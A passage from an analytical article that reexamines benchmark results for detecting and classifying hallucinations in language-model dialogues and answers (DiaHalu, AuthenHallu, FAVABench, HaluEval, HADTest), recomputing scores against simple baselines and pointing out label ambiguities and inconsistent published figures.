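On this reading, GPT-4 missed 297 of the 476 hallucinated dialogues and mislabelled 64 of the 179 it caught. Detection errors therefore accounted for most of its lost score. Perfect labelling would have raised its micro F1 only to 50.14, its F1 for detection. ChatGPT-3.5 flagged just 33 of the 1,103 dialogues, so its results provide almost no evidence of how well it recognises each type.

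The scores for single labels can be turned back into counts too. GPT-4's scores are consistent with 59 correct answers for reasoning errors, 31 for non-factual content, 22 for incoherence, two for irrelevance and one for overreliance, a total of 115. Gemini's are consistent with 42, 22, 25, five and one, in the same order, a total of 95. Both judges clearly did badly on irrelevance and overreliance, but the scores are too coarse to show which label is harder, since one more correct answer would have roughly doubled GPT-4's score on overreliance.

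### Is memory of the conversation the difficulty?

Chen and colleagues concluded that faithfulness errors are harder for models to detect than factual and reasoning errors. They think this is because a judge needs long-term memory of the conversation and has to notice when the topic or the speakers' roles change. A judge can spot a false date in a single sentence but has to compare a reply with an earlier one to find a contradiction.

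The evidence comes from comparing the four domains. Incoherence, irrelevance and overreliance mostly occur in task-oriented dialogues and chit-chat, while knowledge-grounded and reasoning dialogues mostly contain the more direct errors. The table gives F1 for detection, and its last column shows the score a judge would get by flagging every dialogue.

| Domain | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | ChatGPT-3.5 | Flagging everything |
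|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge-grounded | 45.83 | 33.18 | 1.14 | 63.35 |
| Task-oriented | 43.40 | 45.00 | 4.93 | 52.63 |
| Chit-chat | 32.31 | 49.67 | 9.26 | 54.70 |
| Reasoning | 67.23 | 60.63 | 11.11 | 66.84 |
| All | 50.14 | 47.26 | 6.27 | 60.29 |

All three judges scored highest on reasoning. GPT-4 scored lower on chit-chat, and slightly lower on task-oriented dialogues, than on knowledge-grounded ones. Gemini and ChatGPT-3.5 scored lowest on knowledge-grounded dialogues, where the errors are supposed to be more obvious. GPT-4 and Gemini also differed by type of hallucination. GPT-4 scored slightly higher on non-factual content than on incoherence, while Gemini scored much higher on incoherence.

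The imaginary judge scores higher than nearly every real one because F1 does not count clean dialogues that are correctly left unflagged. Balanced accuracy does count them, and it can be calculated from the published precision and recall. In table order, it is 0.63, 0.62, 0.58 and 0.70 for GPT-4, and 0.58, 0.61, 0.64 and 0.66 for Gemini. The two judges therefore still disagree on this fairer measure.

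F1 can be misleading on this dataset. Vukovic, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Low-Level Symbolic Competences for Unsupervised Grounding in Hallucination Detection*, tested a newer model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, on the task-oriented dialogues. Its F1 of 53.48 is ten points above GPT-4's, but its precision of 36.87 and recall of 97.33 imply that it flagged 198 of the 210 dialogues, including 125 of the 135 clean ones. Its balanced accuracy is 0.52, hardly better than guessing, compared with 0.62 for GPT-4.

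The dialogues are also too short for long-range memory to be much of a problem. They average about seven rounds of two turns each, and a turn averages 13 words, so a judge receives a typical dialogue as around 180 words, all at once. It may still mix up who said what.

Vukovic and colleagues built a detection method in which a model turns the dialogue into a database, then queries it to check the replies. If keeping track of earlier statements were the main obstacle, this method should help most with incoherence. With GPT-4, however, F1 on incoherence in the task-oriented dialogues rose only from 44.78 to 45.00. F1 on overreliance rose from 0 to 40.00, but a single correct answer can produce a score of 40.00. The incoherence result is evidence against memory being the main obstacle, but it does not rule that out, because the test is small and a poor database would also leave the score unchanged.

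On the task-oriented dialogues alone, GPT-4 without the database scored 44.78 on incoherence and 33.33 on non-factual content, whereas over the whole dataset it scored higher on non-factual content. A label's score therefore seems to depend partly on the kind of conversation.

Some of the difficulty probably comes from the instructions. When Chen and colleagues defined incoherence in the prompt, they left out inappropriate replies and shortened "factual and relevant nonsense" to "factual nonsense". A model could easily interpret that as nonsense about facts and apply the non-factual label instead.

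Overreliance poses its own problem because the statement the assistant wrongly accepts often comes from the user. A judge that reads from the top and reports the first error type it finds may well stop at that statement and answer "non-factual". The detection prompt specified whose turns to check, but the type prompt did not.

Even without that problem, the labels "non-factual" and "overreliance" are hard to separate. *Temporal Graph Network* (Rathore, Aneesh and Singh, 2026) includes two similar dialogues from DiaHalu. In one, the user asks which psychic phenomenon has been scientifically demonstrated, and the assistant answers that remote viewing has. In the other, the user asks about Chen Li of Harvard University, an invented professor, and the assistant describes his work on biomaterials. Both assistants accept a false premise and add false details, but the annotators labelled the first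 dialogue non-factual and the second overreliance.

These problems suggest that unclear boundaries between labels explain at least some of what Chen and colleagues attribute to memory. The published totals do not show which wrong labels the judges chose, so it is impossible to work out from them how much the unclear boundaries explain.

### Mathematics gives the reasoning label away

The high scores for reasoning errors have a separate explanation. Chen and colleagues included in the type prompt their rule that every error in a mathematics dialogue gets this label. Once a judge has flagged such a dialogue, it can choose the right label by recognising that the topic is mathematics, without identifying the error.

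It is possible to work out what the topic alone is worth. Take a rule that labels all 259 mathematics dialogues "reasoning error" without reading further. Nearly all the hallucinations in these dialogues carry that label, so suppose that all 130 do. The rule then catches every one of them and raises 129 false alarms:

$$F1 = \frac{2 \times 130}{259 + 130} = 0.668$$

This rule scores 66.8 on Chen and colleagues' scale, 11 points above GPT-4 and 21 above Gemini, even though it cannot distinguish a correct solution from a wrong one.

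The classifier that Rathore and colleagues trained on DiaHalu behaves somewhat like this rule. They represented each turn by a sentence embedding, a list of numbers that roughly captures what it is about. They linked turns that were consecutive or mentioned the same names, passed information along the links, and trained a small network to choose between the five labels and "factual", their label for a dialogue without hallucinations. They trained it on 80% of the dialogues, tested it on the rest, and averaged the results over 25 runs. On the same scale as before, its F1 was 66 for reasoning errors, 33 for non-factual content, 16 for overreliance, 2 for incoherence and 0 for irrelevance.

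A small model of this kind is well suited to recognising a topic but not to checking arithmetic, and its score on reasoning errors is almost the same as the rule's. Rathore and colleagues partly attribute the differences between labels to the number of training examples. This is a reasonable explanation for the three rare labels, but it does not explain the gap between reasoning errors and non-factual content, which are both common. The classifier did learn something besides the topic, since 62% of its reasoning labels were correct, compared with 50% for the rule. What it learned is unclear, but it may have picked up differences in style between ChatGPT-3.5 and GPT-4, for example.

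GPT-4 correctly flagged 80 of the mathematics dialogues but apparently labelled the error as reasoning in only 59 of them, so it did not always choose the label by topic. If it had applied the rule in its prompt to every mathematics dialogue it flagged, its score would have been about 67 instead of 55.66. Its score therefore reflects both recognising the topic and judging the error.

A model cannot detect errors from the topic alone, because about half the mathematics dialogues contain no errors. GPT-4's balanced accuracy of 0.70 on these dialogues, its best in any domain, is fair evidence that it noticed mathematical errors more readily than others, but not that it could tell a bad inference from a false fact. To test that, the dataset would need factual errors in the mathematics dialogues and bad inferences in the others, all labelled by type.

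### Real conversations: AuthenHallu

Ren and colleagues objected that researchers' simulated conversations are simpler and more uniform than real ones. They started from LMSYS-Chat-1M, which contains one million conversations between people and 25 chatbots from April to August 2023. They kept English conversations with exactly two questions and two answers, then dropped any that were unsafe, duplicate or incomplete, or had very short or long questions, which left about 48,000.

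They then grouped the conversations by topic and excluded the groups that mostly concerned stories or computer code, which are hard to mark objectively. They took 400 of the remaining 25,600 conversations, drawing from each group in proportion to its size and choosing those closest to its centre. This favours typical questions over odd ones. The answers also come from early chatbots. Vicuna-13B, an open model from 2023, wrote the answers in almost 46% of the conversations, and GPT-4 in just over 1%.

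Three annotators labelled the first 200 conversations, with moderate agreement, and one of them labelled the other 200. Of the 800 question-and-answer pairs, 251 contained a hallucination. The annotators classed 157 of these as fact-conflicting, 85 as input-conflicting and nine as context-conflicting. Conversations about mathematics and about dates had the highest hallucination rates, at 60% each, but the scheme has no label for reasoning errors.

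Ren and colleagues tested six open models. The number at the end of each name is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values it learns in training. Qwen-3-32B had the best F1 in detection, at 63.91, followed by Gemma-3-27B at 61.67. Most of the models scored above 47.8, the F1 from flagging every pair, but only these two caught more than half of the hallucinations.

For type recognition, the models received only the 251 hallucinated pairs, one at a time. The prompt stated that the answer contained a hallucination and defined the three categories, and the models had to reply with one letter. This task is easier than DiaHalu's because the judge does not have to detect the hallucination and chooses from three labels instead of five.

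### Comparison with a constant answer

With 157 of 251 pairs under one label, a judge can score well without reading anything. Suppose it always answers "fact-conflicting". Its recall on that label is 1 and its precision is 157/251, or 0.625, so

$$F1_{\text{fact}} = \frac{2 \times 157}{251 + 157} = 0.770$$

Its F1 on the other two labels is 0, so its weighted F1 is 0.625 × 0.770 = 0.481. The table compares this constant answer with the six models, again on a scale of 0 to 100.

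| Judge | Input-conflicting | Context-conflicting | Fact-conflicting | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 60.12 | 0.00 | 79.23 | 69.92 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 32.14 | 12.00 | 75.29 | 58.41 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.77 | 8.00 | 63.20 | 53.96 |
| Mistral-7B | 23.53 | 11.76 | 65.06 | 49.09 |
| Always "fact-conflicting" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 76.96 | 48.14 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 50.19 | 21.62 | 36.89 | 40.85 |
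| Qwen-2.5-7B | 36.47 | 6.10 | 7.14 | 17.04 |

On fact-conflicting hallucinations, a judge that always gave the same answer would score 76.96. Only Gemma beats this, by little more than two points, while Llama-3.3-70B scores 75.29. On input-conflicting hallucinations, the same constant answer would score 50.60, and again only Gemma does better.

Four models have a higher weighted F1 than the constant answer, but this measure favours them because the constant answer scores 0 on two labels. The constant answer is right on 63% of the pairs. Converting the models' scores back into counts, as with DiaHalu, suggests that Gemma was right on about 70%, Llama-3.3-70B on about 59%, and the other four on fewer than half. So only Gemma was clearly more accurate than the constant answer.

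Qwen-3-32B, the best model at detection, was the second worst at choosing the type. Its scores are consistent with it labelling 174 pairs input-conflicting, twice the true number, and only 49 fact-conflicting, of which 38 would be correct. Its main problem seems to have been choosing input-conflicting too often. The prompt may have contributed by defining input-conflicting as "the model does not answer the question", since a judge could take a wrong answer as a failure to answer.

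Ren and colleagues observe that most of the models did better on fact-conflicting hallucinations than on the other two types, and compare this with Chen and colleagues' finding about faithfulness. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because F1 favours the more common label. A judge that mistook 20 fact-conflicting pairs for input-conflicting ones, made 20 mistakes in the other direction, and got everything else right would have an F1 of 87 on fact-conflicting, the more common label, and 76 on input-conflicting. Label frequency alone could therefore produce a difference of this size, even if models found the two types equally difficult.

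### What nine context-conflicting cases can show

The context-conflicting scores range from 0 to 21.62, but they are based on only nine answers. A model that recognises half of such cases on average could easily recognise anywhere from two to seven of these nine, so the ranking of the models on this label is close to meaningless.

Gemma caught none of the nine, which would be unlikely if it recognised more than about 30% of similar cases. It still had the best weighted F1, because the label carries only 3.6% of the weight.

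False alarms are easier to measure because "context-conflicting" is the wrong label for 242 pairs. Qwen-2.5-7B's scores are consistent with it choosing that label 155 times and being right five times, which is a clear sign of overuse regardless of what the nine cases are like.

The nine cases also do not show that chatbots rarely contradict themselves. Ren and colleagues kept only conversations with two questions, which leaves little earlier text to contradict, whereas DiaHalu's dialogues have six to ten rounds. In the main test, the judge saw only one of the two questions and its answer, so it could only have recognised a contradiction within that answer.

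Ren and colleagues also tried showing the judge the earlier question and answer when it labelled the later one. F1 on context-conflicting hallucinations rose for two models and fell for four, so seeing more of the conversation did not reliably help with the label that depends on it most. This is weak evidence because there were so few cases, but the other labels did not improve much either. Weighted F1 rose by one to four points for Mistral and the two Qwen models and fell for the other three, with Llama-3.3-70B dropping from 58.41 to 50.80.

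It is also doubtful whether the nine belong together. In the example Ren and colleagues print, a user says that a bat and a ball cost $1.20 together and that the ball costs $0.20 more than the bat, then asks for the price of the bat. The model sets up the right equation but simplifies it incorrectly. The annotators called this context-conflicting because the steps are inconsistent, but DiaHalu's annotators would have called it a reasoning error.

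The example of a fact-conflicting answer has a similar flaw. A user asks whether an object that falls 100 metres hits the ground with the same energy as an object gains when lifted 100 metres. The model gives the same formula for both but concludes that the energies differ. This conclusion is false, so the label is correct, but it also doesn't follow from the rest of the answer. A judge could therefore reasonably have chosen "context-conflicting" and would have been marked wrong.

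## Factual answers marked error by error

For DiaHalu and AuthenHallu, judges had to choose one label for a whole dialogue or answer. Mishra and colleagues also wanted to locate each error. For FAVABench, the test set they published with the FAVA detector in 2024, annotators marked every faulty span in a set of factual answers and gave it one of the six FAVA labels: entity, relation, sentence, invented, subjective or unverifiable. An answer, or even a single sentence, can therefore carry several labels.

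### Prompts, answers and annotators

FAVABench starts from 200 requests for information, 50 from each of four sources. Two sources were existing prompt collections, Open Assistant and No Robots. Mishra and colleagues wrote 50 harder prompts themselves and made the last 50 by fitting entries from a dataset of structured facts into a template. The prompts range from "When was Samsung founded?" to a request to explain an Italian football club, including its ground and league. ChatGPT-3.5, Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 70B each answered all 200 prompts zero-shot, which produced 600 answers.

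Two students marked each answer, using a Wikipedia article and the first page of Google results. They agreed on whether a sentence contained an error 75.1% of the time, and on the exact type of error 60.3% of the time. The test set contains 902 annotated passages but only 600 different answers, so some answers must appear more than once. Where the two students disagreed about a repeated answer, no detector can match both sets of marks.

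The first six rows of the table give each label's percentage of the errors in a model's answers, and the last row gives the percentage of answers with at least one error.

| Label | ChatGPT | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | 42.7 | 48.6 | 55.7 |
| Relation | 4.7 | 3.4 | 2.8 |
| Sentence | 18.9 | 15.7 | 19.9 |
| Invented | 14.2 | 17.4 | 9.5 |
| Subjective | 9.9 | 8.6 | 5.8 |
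| Unverifiable | 9.6 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Answers with an error | 59.8 | 70.2 | 64.9 |

About half of the errors were a single wrong name, date or similar item. Claims that the evidence contradicts (entity, relation and sentence errors together) made up 66% of ChatGPT's errors and 78% of the larger Llama model's. Contradictions also outnumber fabrications in *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), a more recent dataset of Arabic answers from the model Fanar-1-9B. Factual contradictions are 58.9% of its marked spans and fabrications are 11.1%, although fabrications reach 28.7% in geography.

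Mishra and colleagues' appendix gives a second set of shares for FAVABench that contradicts the first. Unverifiable statements are the largest group in this set, at 40.3%, and invented ones make up only 3%. These shares may describe an earlier batch of annotations, but Mishra and colleagues don't explain the difference.

### Scoring each sentence six times

Annotators often disagree about where a span begins and ends, so Mishra and colleagues did not score the spans directly. They split each answer into sentences and checked, for each of the six labels, whether the sentence contained an error of that type. Suppose a model writes:

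> The tower opened in 1887 and is the most beautiful building in Paris.

The date is an entity error and the praise is a subjective statement. Suppose also that a detector labels the date correctly but marks the praise as unverifiable.

| Label | Correct answer | Detector | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | yes | yes | true positive |
| Subjective | yes | no | false negative |
| Unverifiable | no | yes | false positive |
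| Relation, sentence, invented | no | no | true negative for each |

Adding up these counts over all sentences gives precision, recall and F1 for each label. The verdict on this sentence counts as correct for detection.

The method ignores where in the sentence the error is. A detector that marked "Paris" as the entity error would get the same credit, because the sentence does contain an entity error. The method also ignores how many errors of one type there are. In one annotated answer, a model gave the publisher of a novel as Faber and Faber, "a British publishing company". The annotators changed the publisher to Viking Press and "British" to "American". These two marked spans count as only one positive for the entity label. That seems fair, since Faber and Faber is British and the second correction is needed only because of the first.

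### How FAVA works

FAVA has two parts. A retriever searches a January 2023 copy of the English Wikipedia and selects five passages related to the answer. An editing model then reads the passages and the answer, and rewrites the answer with each error labelled and either corrected or struck out.

In an example from Mishra and colleagues, an answer places Lionel Messi at a club in Barcelona and mentions a 2017 film called "The Messi Diaries". One retrieved passage calls him captain of Inter Miami, and another lists documentaries about him. FAVA labels "Barcelona" as an entity error and replaces it with "Miami". It labels the sentence about the film as invented.

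The editing model is Llama 2 7B with further training. It needed many more examples than people could affordably annotate, so Mishra and colleagues made 35,074 texts with inserted errors:

1. ChatGPT rewrote a Wikipedia passage as a tweet, a speech or some other kind of text, using only the information in the passage. For 5,000 of the texts, it wrote a question and a correct answer instead.
2. ChatGPT or GPT-4 inserted errors one type at a time and tagged each of them. GPT-4 wrote the invented and unverifiable claims, because ChatGPT struggled to make the subtler types plausible.
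3. The researchers removed the tags to get the faulty text that FAVA would receive, and reversed the edits to get the corrected text that it should produce. They supplied the original passage as a reference, mixed with four others.

They inserted one type at a time because ChatGPT confused the types when it had to insert several at once. People rated 50 of the finished texts on a scale from 0 to 2. These texts averaged 1.66 for following the labelling scheme and 1.36 for realism. Texts in which a model had inserted all the errors together averaged 1.1 and 0.9.

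The six error types are about equally common in FAVA's training texts. Relation errors, for example, make up 19.9% of the inserted errors but less than 5% of natural ones. This balance gives FAVA enough examples to learn the rare labels, but it may also lead FAVA to use them too often. On ChatGPT's answers, only 20% of FAVA's relation labels were correct.

### Results for GPT-4 and FAVA

The table gives 2024 F1 scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, for each group of answers. Developers have since replaced both models. The plain means are recalculated from the six scores above them.

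| Label | ChatGPT's answers: GPT-4 | ChatGPT's answers: FAVA | Llama 70B's answers: GPT-4 | Llama 70B's answers: FAVA | Llama 7B's answers: GPT-4 | Llama 7B's answers: FAVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | 38.6 | 54.5 | 55.5 | 57.3 | 45.4 | 58.3 |
| Relation | 16.6 | 25.0 | 60.0 | 34.5 | 23.1 | 38.7 |
| Sentence | 17.9 | 66.7 | 21.2 | 27.7 | 28.8 | 24.2 |
| Invented | 22.2 | 16.7 | 15.4 | 52.2 | 15.4 | 58.9 |
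| Subjective | 50.0 | 70.5 | 2.0 | 31.3 | 3.4 | 31.3 |
| Unverifiable | 17.2 | 35.3 | 25.0 | 43.4 | 28.6 | 44.4 |
| Plain mean | 27.1 | 44.8 | 29.9 | 41.1 | 24.1 | 42.6 |
| Published overall score | 34.2 | 48.1 | 42.5 | 47.2 | 47.3 | 39.6 |
| Detection of any error | 60.8 | 79.6 | 74.2 | 80.3 | 72.1 | 79.9 |

Both models were much better at detecting errors than at identifying their type. FAVA had retrieved passages to work from, while GPT-4 received only the definitions and worked examples, because supplying the passages would have cost too much. FAVA's lead is therefore due to the passages as well as its training.

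In a separate check, people searched the web to assess 50 of FAVA's outputs. They judged 55.7% of its labels and 63.5% of its edits correct. An edit can be correct even when the label is wrong, since a made-up sentence should be deleted whether it is labelled "invented" or "unverifiable".

### Figures that do not agree

Mishra and colleagues define the overall score as the plain mean of the six F1 scores, but none of their published overall scores equals that mean. They do not explain how they computed the published scores, and Ecosyste.ms' *FAVA*, a copy of the instructions for their code, contains no formula either.

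The appendix gives overall precision and recall for ChatGPT as a detector, with and without retrieved passages. On the answers of ChatGPT and Llama 70B, its published overall scores match the harmonic mean of the two. This suggests a micro average. But a micro average over the six labels equals a weighted average of their F1 scores:

$$F1_{\text{micro}} = \frac{\sum_t w_t \, F1_t}{\sum_t w_t}$$

Here *w* is the number of sentences the detector labelled *t* plus the number the annotators labelled *t*. A weighted average cannot be higher than the highest score in it, but on Llama 7B's answers GPT-4's overall score is 47.3 and its best label score is 45.4. Either the overall score includes something besides the six labels, or one of the figures is wrong.

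The averaging method affects which model scores higher. FAVA's plain mean is 11 to 19 points above GPT-4's on all three groups of answers. But its published overall score on Llama 7B's answers is almost eight points below GPT-4's, even though FAVA scored higher on five of the six labels.

Some of the scores for individual labels are also doubtful. The appendix gives FAVA's precision and recall on two groups of answers, and four of the twelve published F1 scores differ by more than nine points from the F1 calculated from those figures.

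| Label and group of answers | Published F1 | F1 from precision and recall |
|---|---|---|
| Entity, ChatGPT's answers | 54.5 | 43.1 |
| Sentence, ChatGPT's answers | 66.7 | 57.2 |
| Invented, Llama 70B's answers | 52.2 | 34.5 |
| Subjective, Llama 70B's answers | 31.3 | 67.0 |

### The order of difficulty changes with the answers

Mishra and colleagues conclude that FAVA is good at recognising sentence, subjective and entity errors but still limited on invented and unverifiable ones. This matches its results on ChatGPT's answers. On the answers of both Llama models, however, FAVA scored lower on sentence errors than on any other type, in both the published and the recalculated scores.

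GPT-4's order changed even more. It recognised subjective statements best in ChatGPT's answers but worst in both Llama models' answers, and relation errors worst in ChatGPT's answers but best in Llama 70B's.

Small numbers probably explain part of this. On relation errors in ChatGPT's answers, recall was 33.3% for FAVA and 41.7% for ChatGPT with retrieved passages. Those figures would result if only 12 sentences had such errors and the two systems found four and five of them. Each sentence would then change recall by about eight points.

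Entity errors are the only type that both models recognised fairly well in every group. They are also by far the most common type, and F1 tends to be higher for common labels, so the scores don't show that a wrong name is easier to recognise than a wrong verb.

### Showing that nothing supports a claim

Invented and unverifiable claims are still likely to be hard to recognise, because showing that a claim has no support would require checking every document that might support it. Mishra and colleagues think FAVA's five passages are often too few for this.

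Let *W* be everything on the web and *E* the part that a search returns. With ⊨ again meaning "gives sufficient evidence for", the two conditions for a claim *c* are:

$$\text{contradicted: some } d \in E \text{ has } d \models \neg c$$

$$\text{without evidence: no } d \in W \text{ has } d \models c \text{ or } d \models \neg c$$

The first condition can be settled using *E* alone, but the second concerns all of *W*. A search that finds nothing shows only that a claim is "undetermined" relative to the evidence, in Belikova and Rykov's term, and another document could change that. Liu and colleagues also note that whether a span in FAVABench counts as contradictory or unverifiable depends on what was retrieved.

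Even a fairly good search for evidence can cause many false alarms. Suppose 90 of 100 claims have support somewhere, and the search finds it 80% of the time. A detector that flags every claim for which the search finds no support will flag all ten unsupported claims and 18 supported ones, so its precision is only 36%. If the search succeeds 95% of the time, precision rises to 69%. FAVA shows a similar imbalance on invented claims in ChatGPT's answers, with 50% recall and 10% precision.

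FAVA's training may have made this worse. In the training data, the original passage was always among the references and the rewritten text used only information from that passage, so a claim missing from the references was almost certainly an inserted error. Real answers contain many true details that five Wikipedia passages don't cover. If FAVA learned to treat missing support as a sign of error, it would flag those details too.

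The annotators had the same difficulty. They were told to list the top ten web pages they had looked through before labelling a claim unverifiable, so the label means that a short search did not settle whether the claim was true. They also labelled a cricket ground at Bost University in Afghanistan "invented", although finding nothing about such an obscure place is weak evidence that it doesn't exist.

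Better retrieval improved FAVA's corrections. Mishra and colleagues had it edit biographies written by Alpaca 13B, an early open model, and estimated the share of facts that Wikipedia supported. The share was 42.5% before editing, 44.2% when FAVA used one retrieved passage and 47.0% when it used five. It reached 51.8% when they added the introduction of the person's Wikipedia article and put the most relevant passages closest to the text being edited. They did not break these gains down by error type, so it is unclear whether the gains were largest for invented claims.

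### Later scores

Some later studies used FAVABench with fewer labels. *FACTS&EVIDENCE* (2025) describes a tool that searches the live web and compares several pieces of evidence for each claim. The paper reports only whether each sentence contains an error. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) uses two broader types, contradiction and fabrication, and adds examples from HAD's test set because FAVABench has fewer than 400 samples of each.

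*FRED* (Tan, Huang and Wu, 2025) kept all six labels but tested models on FAVA's inserted errors, not on the natural errors in FAVABench. Its scores therefore can't update the 2024 results, but they offer a rough test of the explanation about search. Each faulty text in FAVA's data comes with the passage it was based on, so a model can check for missing support by reading that passage.

| Label | GPT-4.1 mini | o3 | Phi-4, trained on inserted errors |
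|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | 34.3 | 67.2 | 54.9 |
| Relation | 39.7 | 40.0 | 62.9 |
| Sentence | 53.1 | 65.5 | 81.8 |
| Invented | 50.0 | 72.5 | 93.6 |
| Subjective | 71.7 | 59.6 | 85.1 |
| Unverifiable | 37.1 | 69.4 | 90.3 |
| Detection of any error | 82.3 | 89.7 | 92.1 |

Both o3 and Phi-4 scored highest on invented and unverifiable claims. Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, had been trained on similar inserted errors and may have recognised their style. Tan and colleagues did not train OpenAI's o3 this way, so its scores are better evidence that these claims are easier to recognise when the relevant source is available. However, they describe o3 as another name for GPT-4o, which is a different model, so it is unclear which one they tested.

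The pattern was similar for errors inserted into answers about financial documents, again with the source supplied. On these, o3 scored 78.9 on unverifiable statements but 29.4 on contradictory ones. GPT-4.1 mini fit the pattern less well. Its second-lowest score on FAVA's data was for unverifiable claims, so having the right passage does not help every model equally.

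## Experiments in which the error type is fixed in advance

Some types of error occur naturally more often than others, and people often disagree about which label fits an error. Researchers can reduce both problems by choosing the error type in advance. They take a correct text, have a model insert one error of that type, discard failed attempts, and test whether a detector identifies the type.

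Suppose the visitor's leaflet now has the right date, and a correct summary reads "The tower opened in 1889, and staff close the top floor in strong wind." A researcher can change the year to 1887 to create a contradiction with the input, add that the guards feed the pigeons to create baseless information, or delete the rule about the wind to create an omission. This turns one summary into three test items, each with a known error.

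Fixing the error type in advance is most useful for rare types. In *K-FinHallu* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a set of Korean conversations about finance, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash each answered the same 404 questions. Only three of the 808 answers were irrelevant. At that rate, collecting 100 natural examples would take about 27,000 answers, whereas a model can write 100 on request.

### HaluEval and the errors that ChatGPT missed

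Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) used this design in *HaluEval*, with 10,000 items each from existing collections of questions, dialogues and news summaries. They gave ChatGPT each correct text with a list of three or four error patterns. ChatGPT wrote two hallucinated versions under different prompts and picked the more convincing one.

The researchers then showed ChatGPT either the correct or the hallucinated version of each item and asked whether it contained a hallucination. ChatGPT correctly judged 62.59% of the answers, 72.40% of the dialogue replies and 58.53% of the summaries, where guessing would give about 50%. It did not have to identify the type of hallucination, so the only evidence about types comes from sorting the missed hallucinations by pattern.

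In all three tasks, over half of the misses came from the first pattern on the list. Li and colleagues describe this pattern as factually correct content that conflicts with the context, but their prompts describe a different first pattern for each task.

| Task | First pattern in the prompt | Share of the errors written | Share of ChatGPT's misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | The answer contradicts the supplied knowledge | 22.8% | 50.1% |
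| Dialogue | A very similar name replaces the right one | 83.3% | 52.2% |
| Summaries | The summary is true, but the document does not support all of it | 26.1% | 80.3% |

Only the pattern for summaries involves true content. In the dialogue example, the reply says that Steven Spielberg directed *The Dark Knight*, which is false because Christopher Nolan did. Even in the summaries, the document doesn't support the extra detail but need not contradict it. The well-known finding that ChatGPT mostly missed true statements that conflicted with their context therefore applies to at most one of the three tasks.

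The finding is at least plausible for summaries, and the test prompt may have contributed to it by telling ChatGPT to judge by the listed error types "and the world knowledge". A model that relies on world knowledge will tend to accept a true detail even if it is not in the document.

A pattern can also account for most misses just because it is common. The first dialogue pattern made up 83.3% of the errors but only 52.2% of the misses, which suggests that ChatGPT recognised it more reliably than the other two. The miss rate for each pattern would settle this, but it cannot be calculated from the published counts, because Li and colleagues report 3,106 missed summaries of the first pattern although ChatGPT had written only 2,614 summaries of that pattern.

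### How Xu and colleagues built HADTest

HADTest, the test set for the HAD models, covers all eleven HAD labels. Xu and colleagues started from correct outputs for 13 kinds of task, including summaries, poems, dialogue and school mathematics. They gave GPT-4o a correct output, the definition of one label and three examples, and it inserted a single error. GPT-4o then checked the results against written criteria for that label, and 82.3% passed.

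For the test set, two annotators checked 1,240 of these items by hand. Only 66.37% met the criteria, and the annotators edited many of the others to fix them. The finished set has 1,124 hallucinated items and 1,124 clean ones. Nobody checked the 90,172 training examples by hand, so many may contain an error that doesn't match its label. GPT-4o's own check seems to have made little difference, because a model trained on examples without that check had a macro F1 of 75.65, compared with 76.29 for HAD-14B.

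HAD-14B is the open model Qwen2.5 14B, trained further on these examples. Xu and colleagues compared it with general models that received the eleven definitions and two worked examples, one clean and one hallucinated. The table gives percentages. Type accuracy counts "no hallucination" as a twelfth label.

| Model | Detection accuracy | Type accuracy | Balanced accuracy over the 12 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
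| HAD-14B | 89.10 | 83.05 | 77.38 |
| GPT-4o | 63.08 | 40.30 | 46.61 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 58.50 | 39.72 | 38.48 |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.19 | 29.76 | 32.00 |
| Always "no hallucination" | 50.00 | 50.00 | 8.33 |

The last row is calculated for comparison and shows a judge that calls every item clean. Such a judge would have higher type accuracy than GPT-4o, because half the items are clean, but far lower balanced accuracy.

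The difference between the first two columns also shows how often a model found a hallucination but chose the wrong label, because clean items count the same way in both. For GPT-4o, the difference is 22.78% of 2,248 items, or 512, which is almost half of the hallucinated items. For HAD-14B, it is 136 items.

GPT-4o was bad at naming the types of errors that it had written itself, so being able to produce a type of error did not enable it to name that type afterwards. But HAD-14B had learned the boundaries between labels from thousands of examples, while GPT-4o saw one hallucinated example for eleven labels. GPT-4o's prompt also lacked the criteria that the annotators used to separate similar labels. The gap between the models therefore shows how much training on this scheme helps, but is little evidence of whether GPT-4o understood what was wrong with each text.

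### HAD-14B's scores on the eleven types

| Label | Items | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural incoherence | 197 | 93.89 | 85.79 | 89.66 |
| Baseless information | 127 | 86.18 | 83.46 | 84.80 |
| Fabricated entity | 74 | 90.16 | 74.32 | 81.48 |
| Contradiction within output content | 152 | 78.26 | 71.05 | 74.48 |
| Contradiction with input content | 150 | 81.90 | 63.33 | 71.43 |
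| Information omission | 95 | 74.42 | 67.37 | 70.72 |
| Fictional attribution | 67 | 97.37 | 55.22 | 70.48 |
| Task type inconsistency | 40 | 49.30 | 87.50 | 63.06 |
| Task requirement inconsistency | 102 | 50.56 | 44.12 | 47.12 |
| Factual recall error | 66 | 41.18 | 31.82 | 35.90 |
| Factual inference error | 54 | 69.23 | 16.67 | 26.87 |
| No hallucination | 1,124 | 86.76 | 86.30 | 86.53 |

A detector can find structural incoherence, such as a recipe that lists the milk twice, from the output alone, but it needs the relevant fact to find a factual recall error. Xu and colleagues attribute the two lowest scores to a lack of background knowledge, and adding retrieved passages raised both scores.

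The two labels with the worst results were among those with the most training examples, so a shortage of examples does not explain those results. The training set had about 9,000 examples of each factual label and only about 2,500 of structural incoherence.

HAD-14B recognised fabricated entities well, even though detecting them also depends on outside knowledge. FAVA did much worse on inventions that occurred naturally in ChatGPT's answers, where its precision was 10%. One possible reason for the difference is that GPT-4o's inventions are easy to spot. For example, the "Sapphire Lattice" that supposedly turns tropical seas turquoise sounds made up even to a reader who knows nothing about oceans.

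HAD-14B also did poorly on the instruction labels. It caught most of the 40 real cases of "task type inconsistency", but it used the label 71 times, and nearly half of those were false alarms. It missed more than half of the failures to meet a requirement. Whether a response meets a requirement is often a matter of degree, such as how broad a category must be to count as "high level".

### Two macro F1 scores for one model

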